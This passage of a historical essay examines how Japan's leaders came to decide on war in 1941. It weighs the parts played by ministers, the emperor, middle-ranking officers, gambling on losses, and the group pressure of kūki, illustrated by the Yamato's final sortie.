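According to JACAR, the Sugiyama Memorandum concentrates on what Tōjō said and records that he held firmly to the September decision. He argued that the army was already preparing for war on the basis of that decision, and that to stop, the government and the high command would both need solid grounds for believing that the talks would succeed.

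This is close to submission to faits accomplis, and the army recorded it at the time. But Tōjō was not simply submitting, because the September decision supported his own aim of keeping troops in China.

According to JACAR's English summary of the Confidential War Diary, Konoe said that day that Oikawa's failure to speak his mind was a "complete avoidance of responsibility", and that if Oikawa could not say whether to wage war, he should do what he had confidence in. In the summary, an unnamed critic then harshly criticizes this as "irresponsible nonsense". The most likely critics are Tōjō and the staff officer who kept the diary, with Konoe as the target, but the English wording is ambiguous. Konoe reports no such exchange in his memoir. Whoever the critic was, men at the center of the government were accusing one another of avoiding responsibility nearly two months before Pearl Harbor,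 so they evidently understood what taking responsibility for the decision would have meant.

### What the navy would not say

Konoe appealed to Tōjō again on the morning of 14 October. He said that he bore a heavy responsibility for the war in China and could not agree to start another, far larger one whose outcome he could not foresee. Tōjō answered that if Japan gave in, the Americans would only demand more, and that a withdrawal would damage the army's fighting spirit. At the cabinet meeting that followed, he argued excitedly against continuing the talks. The other ministers were so taken aback that nobody replied, and they moved on to other business.

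That afternoon Mutō visited Tomita. He believed that Konoe could not make up his mind because the navy could not. The navy had told the army only that it would leave everything to the prime minister, and this was not enough to control the army's own officers. If the navy would openly tell the army that it did not want war, Mutō said, the army could easily restrain them. Tomita took the request to Oka, who replied that the navy could not say this formally. It could say only that the decision was up to the prime minister.

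In the evening Suzuki brought Konoe a message from Tōjō, who had also heard that the navy did not want to fight. Tōjō said he would have to reconsider if Oikawa said so clearly, but he regretted that Oikawa seemed to be making Konoe carry the whole responsibility. If the navy could not make up its mind, Tōjō argued, the September decision had collapsed, and the prime minister, the service ministers and the chiefs of staff had all failed in their duty as advisers to the throne. He said they should all resign and "declare insolvent everything that has happened up to now".

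Of all these men, Oikawa probably had the best chance of preventing the war. Japan could hardly fight the United States without its navy, and Mutō and Tōjō both said that a plain statement from him would change the army's position. They may not have meant it. Such a statement would have let the army retreat and blame the navy. All this comes from Konoe, whose account makes the other two look bad and himself fairly good. Even so, Konoe had known since before the Ogikubo meeting that the navy wanted to avoid war, and his memoir does not suggest that he told Tōjō.

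The navy had several reasons for its silence. Hara Yamato (2025), in *帝国日本の対蘭開戦決定過程と海軍* ("The Navy and Imperial Japan's Decision for War against the Dutch"), describes how cautious naval officers tried to reopen the question on 6 October. They suggested that Japan might be able to fight Britain without fighting the United States, and they disputed the estimates of how many ships Japan would lose in a southern campaign. By the following afternoon the navy had dropped both points. Hara, drawing on Moriyama, suggests that it did so because proving that the September decision rested on bad assumptions would also have proved that the service chiefs had misadvised the emperor. The chiefs would have had to resign, and people would have blamed the navy for the crisis.

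The strong language the navy had drafted in July also made it harder for an admiral to admit that the navy did not want war with the United States. He would have had to explain that language and what the navy's ships had been for.

So Oikawa had the authority to refuse and an opinion about what Japan should do. He offered the decision to Konoe, who briefly accepted it but could not order the army to obey. This fits Maruyama's description well, except that Oikawa's behavior looks more like a calculated refusal to take a position first than a lack of awareness.

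### Starting again from a blank sheet

Tōjō had proposed Prince Higashikuni Naruhiko, a general and a member of the imperial family, as the next prime minister because he thought no ordinary subject could control both services. Kido opposed having a prince in charge when war might follow. Sugaya Yukihiro (2021), in *大東亜戦争期における東條英機と徳富蘇峰* ("Tōjō Hideki and Tokutomi Sohō during the Greater East Asia War"), writes that Kido wanted to keep responsibility from reaching the imperial house and to have a responsible government decide. Kido told Konoe that the choice was between the army minister and the navy minister. Konoe preferred Tōjō, pointing out that Tōjō himself had talked of starting over. He thought a few words from the emperor would make Tōjō more careful still.

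Tōjō became prime minister on 18 October with an instruction from the throne to reconsider policy "from a blank sheet", without regard for the decision of 6 September. Ministers could now question that decision without accusing anybody of having misled the emperor. The prospect of making that accusation had kept the navy silent earlier in the month.

The army's planners did not intend to start over. On the same day, the Army Ministry sent the general staff a list of questions to study, and the War Guidance diarist wrote that the high command saw no room for reconsideration and would go through with it. By 27 October he was losing patience, and complained that the leaders were endlessly debating whether war was possible. He wrote that Japan ought to make up its mind first, then examine whether it had the strength, and arrange matters so that it did.

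The new navy minister, Admiral Shimada Shigetarō, had not served in Konoe's cabinet. According to Hara Yamato, he decided on 31 October to accept war. On the eve of the decisive conference, he asked Tōjō to give the navy priority in steel allocation, and Tōjō agreed at the end of the conference.

This looks like a bargain, and many historians have argued that the navy reluctantly accepted war for the sake of its budget and supplies. Hara thinks they underestimate how much the navy wanted the Dutch East Indies. Its officers had studied an attack there before the embargo, and by the summer of 1941 some of them were planning how Japan would govern the islands. In Hara's view, Shimada weighed the gain of Dutch oil against the likely losses in a war with the United States and chose the oil. The two explanations can both be true, and in either case Shimada made a choice rather than being carried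 along by events.

### Seventeen hours on 1 November

The Liaison Conference met at nine in the morning on 1 November and continued until half past one the next morning. Tōjō put three options before it:

- avoid war and endure the hardship that would follow;
- decide on war at once and stop negotiating in earnest;
- decide on war, but continue negotiating while the forces completed their preparations.

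For the first time that year, the leaders had to choose between mutually exclusive policies. The September paper had combined the policies so that they would not have to choose.

Two civilians, Finance Minister Kaya Okinori and Foreign Minister Tōgō, resisted and leaned toward avoiding war. The Army General Staff wanted to decide on war immediately, while Tōjō favored preparing for war and continuing to negotiate. Kaya asked whether the navy could win if Japan stayed out of war now and the American fleet attacked in three years. Nagano would not promise victory in that case, and he argued for fighting at once because a better time would not come later. Tōgō doubted that the United States would attack at all.

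They settled on the third and then argued over how long Tōgō could keep negotiating. The army staff first proposed a deadline of 13 November. Tōgō objected that he could not conduct diplomacy in so short a time, and they eventually gave him until midnight on 30 November.

Tōgō then surprised the army with a second, more limited proposal to the United States that postponed the question of China. Sugiyama and his deputy opposed it fiercely. Tōgō made it clear that he might resign. During a recess, the army men reasoned that if he did, the cabinet would fall, the next one might oppose war, and the season for operations would pass. They gave way after adding a condition about China.

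Tōgō got his proposal accepted by threatening to resign, and actually resigning would at least have delayed the war. When the others asked him and Kaya to agree to the whole policy, both asked for time to think, and they consented on 2 November.

By his own later account, Tōgō first consulted Hirota, the former prime minister, who advised him to stay in office because a successor would probably support war. The argument was reasonable, but any minister could have made it, and if they all stayed to moderate the policy, none would stop it. Kaya had spent much of the session questioning the chiefs of staff, so he can hardly have thought that others had already made the choice for him.

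### The last two conferences

The Imperial Conference approved the policy on 5 November. Morton calls it substantially the same as the decision of 6 September, because it again combined talks with preparations and a deadline. But under the September decision, the end of the talks would have led to another decision. Japan would now use force at the beginning of December unless the talks succeeded by midnight at the start of 1 December.

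The conference also approved the two proposals to the United States. Under Proposal A, Japan would withdraw from China and Indochina after making peace with the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek. But it would keep troops in some parts of China for a "suitable period", which Japanese officials informally put at about 25 years. Under Proposal B, Tōgō's limited arrangement, Japan would leave southern Indochina at once, and the United States would sell Japan oil and not interfere in its negotiations with China.

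The army staff worried that Proposal B might succeed. On 6 November the War Guidance diarist wrote that Japan was still pursuing both diplomacy and operations but had settled on war. He hoped the talks would fail. Once again, different people were responsible for the two parts of a policy, and some who had agreed to the diplomacy did not want it to work.

Hull rejected Proposal A in mid-November. On 26 November he answered Proposal B with a note that called for Japan to leave China and Indochina, and the Liaison Conference met twice on the 27th as reports of it came in. Tōjō later testified to the Tokyo court that everyone was dumbfounded, regarded the note as an ultimatum and saw no hope in further talks, though he had good reason to describe it that way in court. The War Guidance diary shows that the note made it easier for Japan's leaders to agree on war. The diarist called it a gift from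 heaven because Japan could now easily take the final step.

Hull's note contained no deadline. The ministers' only deadline was the one they had set themselves on 1 November. They could have extended it, although the high command would have protested that the weather was getting worse and the oil was running down. The fleet bound for Hawaii sailed on 26 November with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded, so the military preparations still allowed a change of mind.

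According to Tōjō, all the ministers agreed at a cabinet meeting on 28 November to act on the policy of 5 November, but they left the decision to open hostilities to the Imperial Conference. Any one of them could have refused. Tōgō could no longer use his strongest argument, because Washington had rejected the proposal he had stayed in the cabinet to defend.

The whole cabinet attended the conference on the afternoon of 1 December, which lasted less than two hours. According to the text, the negotiations under the policy of 5 November had failed, and Japan would open hostilities against the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. The text included no alternative, and nobody had to judge whether any prospect of agreement remained. Three days later the Liaison Conference decided to treat the Netherlands as a "quasi-enemy" for the time being and not declare war on it, because the Dutch might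 otherwise destroy their oil installations before Japanese troops could reach them.

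## Whether someone did decide

Several of the men who governed Japan in 1941 could have refused to go to war, and at least one of them, Navy Minister Shimada, seems to have considered the question and chosen to fight. Historians who question the idea that nobody decided have mostly focused on other people. Some argue that the emperor decided on war or could have prevented it, and others blame the staff officers who wrote the policy papers. More recently, some scholars have argued that the leaders knew the odds were bad and gambled anyway.

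### The emperor's questions

The historian Yamada Akira, who has documented the emperor's part in the war in detail, stresses in *Concerning the responsibility of the Emperor of Japan* that only the emperor had the authority to declare war. In 1935 the government officially rejected the theory that he was merely an organ of the state, and declared that he ruled with unlimited authority. Yamada considers it very inaccurate to call him a puppet.

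Komatsu, in *天皇の戦争責任に関する覚書(1)* ("Notes on the Emperor's War Responsibility"), describes how the emperor's consent worked in practice. Officials first told him informally what they were planning, sometimes several times. He asked questions, and they changed or withdrew the proposal. They requested his formal approval only when they were sure of getting it. Kido said after the war that when the emperor was not convinced, the matter was usually suspended or the cabinet reconsidered it. The emperor could therefore block a policy without formally refusing it.

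On 5 September 1941, the day before the Imperial Conference that set the October deadline, the emperor summoned the two chiefs of staff, with Konoe present. According to Sugiyama's notes, which Komatsu reproduces, the emperor asked whether the southern operations would go as planned. He questioned whether the landings would really be so easy, noting that a great many ships had been lost in the landing exercise in Kyushu, and asked about the weather. He reminded Sugiyama of his promise as army minister that Chiang Kai-shek would soon give in, which had still not happened. Then he asked in a loud voice whether Japan could absolutely win. Sugiyama replied that he could not say "absolutely", only that there was a chance. He added that Japan needed peace for twenty or fifty years, and that half a year of peace followed by more trouble was no use. The emperor answered, again in a loud voice, "Ah,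 I understand."

At the conference the next day he read out a poem by his grandfather, Emperor Meiji, which asks why the waves should rage when all the seas are brothers. His defenders hear a plea for peace in it. Komatsu thinks he was only uneasy about whether the plans would work, and the questions he asked later that autumn give this reading some support:

- On 9 September he asked what would happen if the Soviet Union applied pressure in the north during the southern campaign. Sugiyama said that the army could bring troops from China, and the emperor said this put his mind at rest.
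- The next day he approved mobilization, but added that it would presumably stop if Konoe and Roosevelt reached an agreement.
- On 29 September he had Kido look into American stocks of rubber and tin.
- On 13 October he told Kido that if Japan decided on war, it should plan from the start how to end it, and should cultivate the Vatican for that purpose.
- On 3 November he remarked that 8 December, the navy's proposed date, was a Monday. Nagano answered that a day when people were tired after a holiday would be good.

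Komatsu goes too far in concluding that the emperor took the lead in moving Japan toward war and in effect helped plan the operations. Other men had drawn up the plans, and most of the emperor's questions are what a worried superior asks before signing, though they do show that he knew what he was signing.

Komatsu's best evidence comes from 30 November. Kido warned the emperor that there would be no going back once he had given his decision, so if he felt any unease he should make quite sure. The emperor asked the navy minister and Nagano how confident they were. Both answered with some conviction, and the emperor then told Kido to have the prime minister proceed as planned. He behaved like someone who thought the choice was his. But after the conference on 1 December, he told the chiefs of staff that it couldn't be helped that things had come to this, which sounds very like what Tōgō or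 Koiso said in the courtroom.

### The case for a bound monarch

The emperor himself gave a different account. He told *Newsweek* in 1975 that the cabinet had decided on war and that under the constitution he could not overturn its decision. He had told five court officials much the same in the spring of 1946. Wakabayashi's *Emperor Hirohito on Localized Aggression in China* summarizes this earlier "monologue", which a Japanese magazine published in 1990. In it the emperor traced his restraint to 1929, when he lost his temper with Prime Minister Tanaka Giichi over the army's murder of a Manchurian warlord, and the cabinet fell. He said he then vowed to approve every cabinet decision, even those he disagreed with.

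Many Western historians accepted this view. Robert Butow's 1954 book on the surrender described the emperor as watching the politicians with interest and never interfering. The view also has a sound legal basis, because Article 55 made ministers answer for their advice, and a monarch who overruled a united government would have had to answer for the result himself.

Wakabayashi also gives the critics' examples of the emperor intervening. He insisted on crushing the army revolt of February 1936. In 1932 he personally ordered a general to limit the fighting at Shanghai, bypassing the general staff. The monologue is also less credible because he dictated it just before the Tokyo trial, though historians disagree about whether he meant it as a legal defense. Wakabayashi adds that most surviving reports of what the emperor said come from court and civilian officials, which makes him look more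 like a constitutional monarch than a military commander.

Komatsu points out that the cabinet formally approved the declaration of war at 7 a.m. on 8 December, hours after the attacks had begun. This is weak evidence, since all the ministers had already agreed to war at the conference on 1 December. The October instruction to start again "from a blank sheet" is better evidence, because it shows that the emperor could reopen a settled policy without vetoing anything.

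Konoe had hoped for more help of that kind. He complained to Tomita, his chief cabinet secretary, that the emperor would agree with him about the dangers of war, then tell him the next day that he need not worry so much. At each audience the emperor leaned a little further toward war, and he seemed to think he understood military matters better than the prime minister. History Today's *Emperor Hirohito's War*, by the historian Herbert Bix, treats this as a major reason for Konoe's resignation. But Konoe was again explaining his own failure, and Tomita is the only source for the complaint.

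Bix also reports that Yamada found eleven cases of the emperor intervening in military operations. The emperor pressed, for example, for an early attack on the Bataan peninsula in the Philippines and for army aircraft to join the fighting at Guadalcanal. These cases show that he was not a bystander, at least once the war had begun, but they don't show that he chose to go to war. Bix's verdict is more moderate than Komatsu's. He thinks the emperor used his powers inconsistently and was reluctant to fight the Western powers, but disagreed with the military over tactics rather than principles.

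### The Yuzawa memo

Yuzawa Michio, the vice interior minister, met Tōjō and his aides hours before the attack on Pearl Harbor and wrote down what Tōjō told them. The National WWII Museum's *Launching the War?* (2018) recounts that a bookseller kept the memo to himself for nearly a decade because he feared a backlash. The historian Furukawa Takahisa has verified the memo.

Tōjō had just briefed the emperor on the attack. He told the meeting that the emperor "seemed at ease and unshakable once he had made a decision". Tōjō reasoned that the emperor would have looked somewhat grim if he had regretted how the negotiations ended. Tōjō was completely relieved and said that Japan had practically won. Furukawa describes Tōjō as a bureaucrat who reported everything to the emperor and went ahead unless the emperor said no. Furukawa thinks Tōjō could hardly have proceeded without at least the emperor's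 tacit agreement.

The memo is more reliable than the emperor's monologue or Tōjō's January 1948 testimony that the emperor had loved peace until the fighting began, because Yuzawa wrote it at the time and had no court to persuade. Still, it dates from almost a week after the final decision, and it records Tōjō's account of how the emperor's face had looked.

The memo reveals more about Tōjō. Though he was both prime minister and army minister, he spoke of the decision as the emperor's. The emperor had told the chiefs of staff that matters could not be helped. If both remarks are accurate, each man could feel that the choice had not really been his. Historians usually cite the memo as evidence against the emperor, but it also fits Maruyama's argument fairly well.

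### The deadlock of August 1945

The emperor ended the war, so critics ask why he did not prevent it. Even a former aide, Vice Admiral Hirata Noboru, thought the emperor might have intervened at the start, as he did at the end.

By 1945 the Supreme War Direction Council had taken over the Liaison Conference's work. Its six regular members were the prime minister, the foreign, army and navy ministers, and the two chiefs of staff. On 9 August, after the destruction of Hiroshima and the Soviet Union's entry into the war, they met to discuss the Allied demand for surrender. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) gives a detailed account, based largely on interviews with those involved.

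Prime Minister Suzuki Kantarō, Foreign Minister Tōgō and Navy Minister Yonai wanted to accept the Potsdam Declaration if the emperor kept his legal position. Army Minister Anami and the two chiefs of staff, Umezu and Toyoda, had three further conditions: that there be no occupation, that Japan disarm its own forces, and that it try its own war criminals. The full cabinet could not agree either, with nine ministers for acceptance, three for all four conditions and three in between.

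Shortly before midnight the six met again before the emperor. At about three in the morning Suzuki said they had reached no conclusion and proposed asking the emperor what he himself wanted. The emperor sided with Tōgō, and the cabinet then unanimously approved the decision. When the American reply arrived, the argument started again. The government needed the chiefs of staff to sign any request for another Imperial Conference, and they refused. On 14 August Suzuki went to the emperor privately and asked him to call the conference himself. The emperor repeated his opinion at the conference, and the cabinet accepted the surrender.

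His defenders reply that his advisers were divided in 1945 and asked him to choose, whereas in December 1941 they had brought him a united recommendation. That difference is real, but in 1945 he did more than break a tie. In June he had told the six men, on his own initiative, that Japan needed a plan to end the war. *原爆神話は解体されたのか* ("Has the Myth of the Atomic Bomb Been Dismantled?"; Nakatani 2026) draws on a recently published notebook by Tōgō. On 8 August, the day before the deadlock, Tōgō recorded the emperor saying that atomic bombs made even a defense at the shoreline impossible. The emperor also said that Japan must not miss its chance by holding out for better terms, even if it needed three hundred years to recover.

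The historian Akira Iriye takes a position between the two camps in *The Emperor*, an interview with Laurence Rees. He says the emperor approved the war and ended it, and could have expressed his views more clearly at certain points. This seems about right. In November 1941 the emperor could probably have delayed the war by remaining unconvinced, though a delay might not have prevented it.

Maruyama was therefore wrong if he thought that the emperor never treated his authority as his own to use. The evidence on the 1941 decision is mixed. The emperor had the power to refuse and, on 30 November at least, acted as though the choice was his. But the decision was not fully his, because nobody could hold him to account for it, either under the constitution or after the defeat. This weakens Maruyama's argument about psychology but not his argument about institutions.

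### The officers who wrote the papers

The case against the middle-echelon officers begins ten years before Pearl Harbor. Ishiwara Kanji, a staff officer of the Kwantung Army, helped plan the seizure of Manchuria in 1931. He had argued that its resources would meet Japan's immediate needs and prepare it for a great leap forward, though they would not make it the champion of the East. By 1937 he was head of operations at the Army General Staff and wanted to keep the fighting near Beijing from spreading. Mutō Akira, a section chief under him, wanted to strike China one hard blow, and Mutō's side won.

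Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, notes that both men belonged to the Issekikai, a society of ambitious officers formed in 1929. Tōjō was also a member. In 1941 Mutō ran the Military Affairs Bureau. Tanaka Shin'ichi and the War Guidance diarist both wanted war that year. In September Tanaka pressed for a decision for war, and in November the diarist hoped that the talks with Washington would fail.

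Superiors also feared their middle-ranking officers. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey lists the middle ranks of the army and navy among the groups whose possible revolt kept the cabinet from seeking peace in 1944. According to Nakatani, Tōgō arranged for the six members of the Supreme War Direction Council to meet alone from May 1945, mainly to keep hard-line officers of middle rank and below from swaying them. The six agreed not to tell even their deputies that they were seeking peace through the Soviet Union.

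But this arrangement also shows that senior men could exclude their subordinates when they wanted to. In 1941 they had let Mutō and his navy counterpart attend the Liaison Conference as secretaries. The drafters also did not always get their way, as the shelved attack on the Soviet Union and Tōgō's Proposal B showed.

Satō Kenryō, who headed the Army Ministry's Military Affairs Section during the war, denied that juniors had dictated to anyone. He said that every troop dispatch and strategic plan in the war in China had rested on the emperor's orders, and that central headquarters had never been forced to accept what local commanders did. Wakabayashi warns against taking such a sweeping claim literally, and Kobayashi gives a counterexample. In 1938 the general staff planned to reduce its forces in China if the war was not over by 1940, but it gave up the plan because the armies in the field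 objected strongly.

Maruyama's account of pressure from below already allowed for such officers. But he also wrote that he could find no one in Japan who was aware of having started the war, and the War Guidance diary makes that hard to believe. Some officers regarded the war as their own project, although they could not approve it and were unlikely to be held responsible for it. Maruyama's claim therefore has to be narrowed to say that some people clearly wanted the war but were not the ones who had to answer for it.

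Kobayashi goes further and treats the army as a whole as the real decision-maker. He argues that by refusing to leave China, the army ruled out any compromise with the United States and in effect led Japan into war. He thinks its officers were alike enough to count as one actor, though in his own account of 1937 Ishiwara and Mutō were on opposite sides. The army also needed the navy to fight the United States, even though it could block a settlement by itself.

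### Two forecasts

Japan's leaders had been warned that they would lose a war with the United States. The government founded the Total War Research Institute in 1940, and its first students, about three dozen promising officials, officers and company employees, arrived in April 1941. That summer they formed a mock cabinet and simulated the war. They predicted early victories, then a long war that Japan could not sustain, Soviet intervention and defeat. In late August they presented their conclusions to Konoe, Tōjō and other leaders. Some of those present later recalled Tōjō answering that this was only an exercise on paper, that real wars depend on unexpected events, and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either.

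The army had its own forecasters, whose work the economic historian Makino Kuniaki describes in *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論* ("The Conclusions of the Army Akimaru Unit's Economic Research"). After the defeat at Nomonhan in 1939, Colonel Iwakuro Hideo of the Army Ministry wanted a study of economic warfare in case Japan had to fight Britain and the United States. Akimaru Jirō, a lieutenant colonel in the army's accounting branch, recruited economists of rival schools. The central figure was Arisawa Hiromi, who was available because a political prosecution had put him on leave from his university. The economists had to find the enemy's weakest point and estimate how long Japan could hold out.

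In their 1941 reports, the economists found that Britain could not sustain a major war alone, but that Britain and the United States together could do so with resources to spare. The weak point was British shipping, which Germany would have to sink faster than the Allies could replace it. The economists did not think Germany could sustain a long war either, because its economy was close to its limit and would soon decline unless it quickly gained Soviet resources.

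Arisawa later passed on a story that Sugiyama had praised the research but ordered the copies burned because the conclusion contradicted national policy. Makino doubts it, partly because much of the information had already appeared in print and copies survive. He found the report on Germany in a university library in 2013. The following year he bought the missing second volume on Britain and the United States from a secondhand bookseller, as he recounts in *On Report on Allied Economic Capacity for War of the UK and the USA* (2015).

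Prime Minister Ishiba's 2025 statement names both groups among those that had predicted defeat. This is accurate for the institute's students, but the Akimaru reports were less clear-cut, and a reader looking for hope could find it in their passages on British shipping.

### A small chance against certain decline

Leaders who had heard such forecasts still went to war, a decision the United States Strategic Bombing Survey called a "two-way gamble". If Germany defeated the Soviet Union, Japan would need something to bargain with at the peace settlement. If Germany did not, Japan might still persuade the Americans to negotiate by quickly conquering the south and inflicting a series of crushing defeats.

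In his 2018 book on the Akimaru economists, Makino uses prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, to explain why Japan chose war despite the bad odds. If Japan did nothing, he argues, the oil embargo would gradually force it to give in. If it fought, it would very probably suffer a much worse defeat, but there was a small chance that Germany would win, Britain would collapse and the United States would lose interest.

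Kobayashi uses the same theory and gives Kahneman's standard example. Offered either 900 dollars for certain or a 90 percent chance of 1,000 dollars, most people take the 900. If they must choose between a certain loss of 900 dollars and a 90 percent chance of losing 1,000, most people gamble. The average result is the same in each pair, but people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position. Each additional dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

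An example with invented figures shows how this could make a bad war look attractive. Suppose Japan would certainly lose 80 points by waiting. If it went to war, it would have a 90 percent chance of losing 100 points and a 10 percent chance of losing nothing. Suppose also that the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size.

| How the leaders judge | Waiting | War |
|---|---|---|
| By average loss | 80 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
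| By the pain of each loss | √80 ≈ 8.9 | 0.9 × √100 = 9.0 |
| The same, but treating the 10 percent chance as 15 percent | √80 ≈ 8.9 | 0.85 × √100 = 8.5 |

The smaller number is better in each row. Judged by average losses, waiting is clearly the better choice. If the leaders judge by pain instead, the two options are almost equal, and slight overoptimism about the odds makes war look better. If waiting loses only 60 points, it is the better choice in every row.

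So the argument depends heavily on how bad the leaders thought waiting would be. Nagano told the emperor that Japan was running out of supplies and growing steadily poorer, so any war had better come soon. The Planning Board's figures for synthetic oil pointed to another possibility, and Tōgō doubted that the United States would attack at all. "Certain decline" was partly an argument for war as well as a description of Japan's position. Makino himself suggests that the economists might have done more good by giving the leaders a hopeful account of what two or three years of waiting could bring. The Soviet army began to drive the Germans back from Moscow on 5 December, days after Japan's final decision.

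The threat of American rearmament made waiting look worse. Saitō (2015), in *日米開戦の政治経済分析序説* ("An Introduction to the Political Economy of the Outbreak of War between Japan and the United States"), compares the two countries at the start of the war and finds the United States ahead on every measure, but with a military budget only 2.1 times Japan's. The United States had not yet turned most of its industry to war, and an officer who expected it to do so could reasonably think Japan's chances would only get worse.

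### Whose gamble it was

Prospect theory describes individuals, but a dozen men with different interests took part in the decision for war. Kobayashi criticizes an earlier study by Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte (1997) for treating the Liaison Conference as a single decision-maker. He also objects that the minutes from the last months of peace cannot show whether the conference's members were trying to avoid a loss or giving way to the group.

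Tōjō, Shimada and Nagano agreed to the same war, but each was trying to avoid a different loss. By his own account, Tōjō was most concerned about losing China. At the Imperial Conference of 5 November he listed Japan's sacrifices in the war there: a million men sent overseas, more than a hundred thousand dead, four years of hardship and tens of billions of yen. He said that all this had to bear fruit. Shimada was thinking about Dutch oil, and Nagano about a fleet that was losing its advantage.

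The gambling theory is the most direct challenge to Maruyama. On 1 November the Liaison Conference considered avoiding war and argued for hours about the odds, so its members did not simply slip into war. The theory also offers a different cause, the willingness to gamble to avoid losses, which Kahneman found in people who did not live under a sacred emperor.

It does not make divided authority irrelevant, however. Tsuneki (2019), in *特集「リスク選択とデモクラシー」に寄せて* ("On the Special Issue 'Risk Choice and Democracy'"), notes that Makino and the historian Inoue Toshikazu both link the appeal of risky options to the lack of leadership and the split chain of command. Tsuneki concludes that democracies could make the same kind of choice.

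The case of Oikawa, the navy minister in October, shows the connection clearly. An open refusal would have put the blame for a humiliating retreat on him and the navy, whereas all the leaders would have shared the blame for a lost war.

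## Kūki: the pressure of atmosphere

Many Japanese would explain the navy's silence in October 1941 by *kūki*, literally "air", the felt mood of a group that makes dissent seem impossible. The word is in everyday use, and since about 2006 young people have called someone who misses the mood "KY", short for *kūki yomenai*, "can't read the air". Yamamoto Shichihei, a publisher and essayist who had fought in the Philippines as an army officer, built a theory of Japanese decision-making on the word in *"Kūki" no kenkyū* ("A Study of 'Air'", 1977). If he was right, colleagues can keep one another from dissenting even without an emperor above them, much as Dore suspected in his review of Maruyama.

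### Yamamoto's theory

Yamamoto's book opens with an editor from an education magazine asking him about moral education. Yamamoto proposed that schools begin by explaining that Japanese morality is in practice a morality of discrimination. The editor replied that the air in the schools would not allow it, and then that neither would the air in his own office. Emura Hirofumi's *On Japanese "Mood"* (2016), which quotes the book at length, shows that this interested Yamamoto because the editor never argued that the proposal was wrong. The editor accepted or rejected a conclusion according to whether it suited the air, regardless of the discussion.

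Yamamoto defined kūki as a standard of judgment with almost absolute power. A group treats anyone who resists it as a heretic, guilty of what he called the "crime of resisting the air". Even people who know better can give in to it. A teacher may warn his pupils never to do something, then do it himself and explain afterward that he had no choice in the air of the time.

He thought such moods arise when people react to an object or a word as if something sacred were present in it. His example was an excavation in Israel where two Japanese became ill after about a week of carrying human bones, while their Jewish coworkers were unaffected. When a whole group reacts this way to a slogan or the emperor's portrait, a member who cites figures seems to be attacking something holy. The critic Tanizawa Eiichi added that a mood takes time to spread, and he thought Japanese meetings run long because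 the participants are waiting for this to happen rather than debating.

Yamamoto contrasted kūki with "pouring water" (*mizu o sasu*), a common idiom for spoiling a mood. Someone pours water by stating a plain fact that reminds the group of the ordinary limits on what it can do. He described colleagues in publishing who excitedly planned a book until one of them mentioned they had no money. But he did not consider this a lasting cure, because he thought everyday common sense also puts pressure on people and can produce a new mood.

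All this rests on anecdotes, and Yamamoto picked them himself. The most important is about a battleship.

### The Yamato's last voyage

American forces landed on Okinawa on 1 April 1945. The Japanese navy had little fuel and few working ships, but it still had the Yamato, which with her sister ship Musashi was the largest battleship ever built. *H-044-3*, a history of the operation by the US Naval History and Heritage Command, describes the plan. The Yamato, the light cruiser Yahagi and eight destroyers would leave on 6 April, while more than 350 suicide aircraft attacked the American fleet. The ships would reach Okinawa in daylight on 8 April, sink as many transports as they could, run aground and keep firing until their ammunition was gone. The crews would then go ashore and fight to the death beside the army.

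The planners had good reason to expect the ships to sink on the way. They could provide only a few hours of weak air cover. The Japanese navy's own aircraft had sunk battleships at Pearl Harbor and off Malaya in December 1941, as the website Kamikaze Images points out. American aircraft had sunk the Musashi in October 1944. Admiral Toyoda Soemu, who commanded the Combined Fleet before becoming chief of the navy staff, said after the war that he had thought the chances were less than even and that success would have been a miracle.

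Naval leaders had been debating whether to keep the ships at home as a last defense or send them on a voyage that everyone knew they would not return from. On 29 March the emperor listened to a briefing on air attacks around Okinawa and asked what the navy was doing. The admirals took this as criticism, and Toyoda decided to send the ships. His chief of staff, Vice Admiral Kusaka Ryūnosuke, later said that a staff officer named Kami Shigenori took the plan to Toyoda while Kusaka was away, then telephoned Kusaka for his opinion. Kusaka said he answered angrily that it was a little late to ask.

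Vice Admiral Itō Seiichi, who was to lead the force from the Yamato, considered the mission futile and wasteful. Kusaka flew out to make sure he obeyed. According to Kusaka, Itō gave way when asked to be the vanguard of a suicide attack by the whole nation of a hundred million, saying that in that case he understood. Yamamoto concluded that Itō had not been persuaded, but had stopped asking about the operation's purpose and prospects once he realized that the air had already settled the matter.

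The ships' captains met aboard the Yahagi and objected unanimously. They were willing to die, but they thought it foolish to attack in daylight without air cover and did not expect to get near Okinawa. Most wanted to raid American supply lines instead. They gave in after hearing that the emperor wanted the operation, that it would support the suicide aircraft, and that it was an order. Their superiors allowed them to stay behind, but none did. Before sailing, the force put ashore 67 newly arrived midshipmen, the sick and the oldest sailors.

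American codebreakers had read the orders. Carrier aircraft attacked shortly after half past twelve on 7 April, and within two hours the Yamato had capsized and exploded, still far from Okinawa. Of the 3,332 men aboard, 3,055 died. The Yahagi and four destroyers also sank. The Naval History and Heritage Command gives a total of about 4,242 Japanese dead, though its figures for the individual ships add up to roughly 4,040. The Americans lost about a dozen aircraft. Shortly before the Yamato sank, Itō cancelled the operation by flag signal so that the remaining ships could try to return home, then went to his cabin and died with the ship.

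Vice Admiral Ozawa Jisaburō was vice chief of the Navy General Staff at the time. The magazine *Bungei Shunjū* printed his comments in August 1975, some years after his death. He had said that, given the "general air", he thought the sortie was natural, both at the time and in retrospect. Yamamoto was astonished. He wrote that people who called the operation reckless had detailed data to support them, while those who called it natural had only the air.

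### Obedience, groupthink and pluralistic ignorance

Western psychologists have other names for situations in which a group goes along with a bad plan. These situations differ mainly in what each member privately thinks, and so in what might stop the group.

| | What members think | Why they go along | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | They may object. | Someone in authority has told them to. | The superior withdraws the order, or others refuse it. |
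| Groupthink | They come to believe in the plan. | They value unity and stop looking for faults. | An outsider or an appointed critic challenges the plan. |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most of them object. | Each wrongly believes that the others agree. | They learn what the others really think. |
| Kūki | Many object, and may know that others do too. | Opposing the mood feels impossible. | Someone "pours water". |

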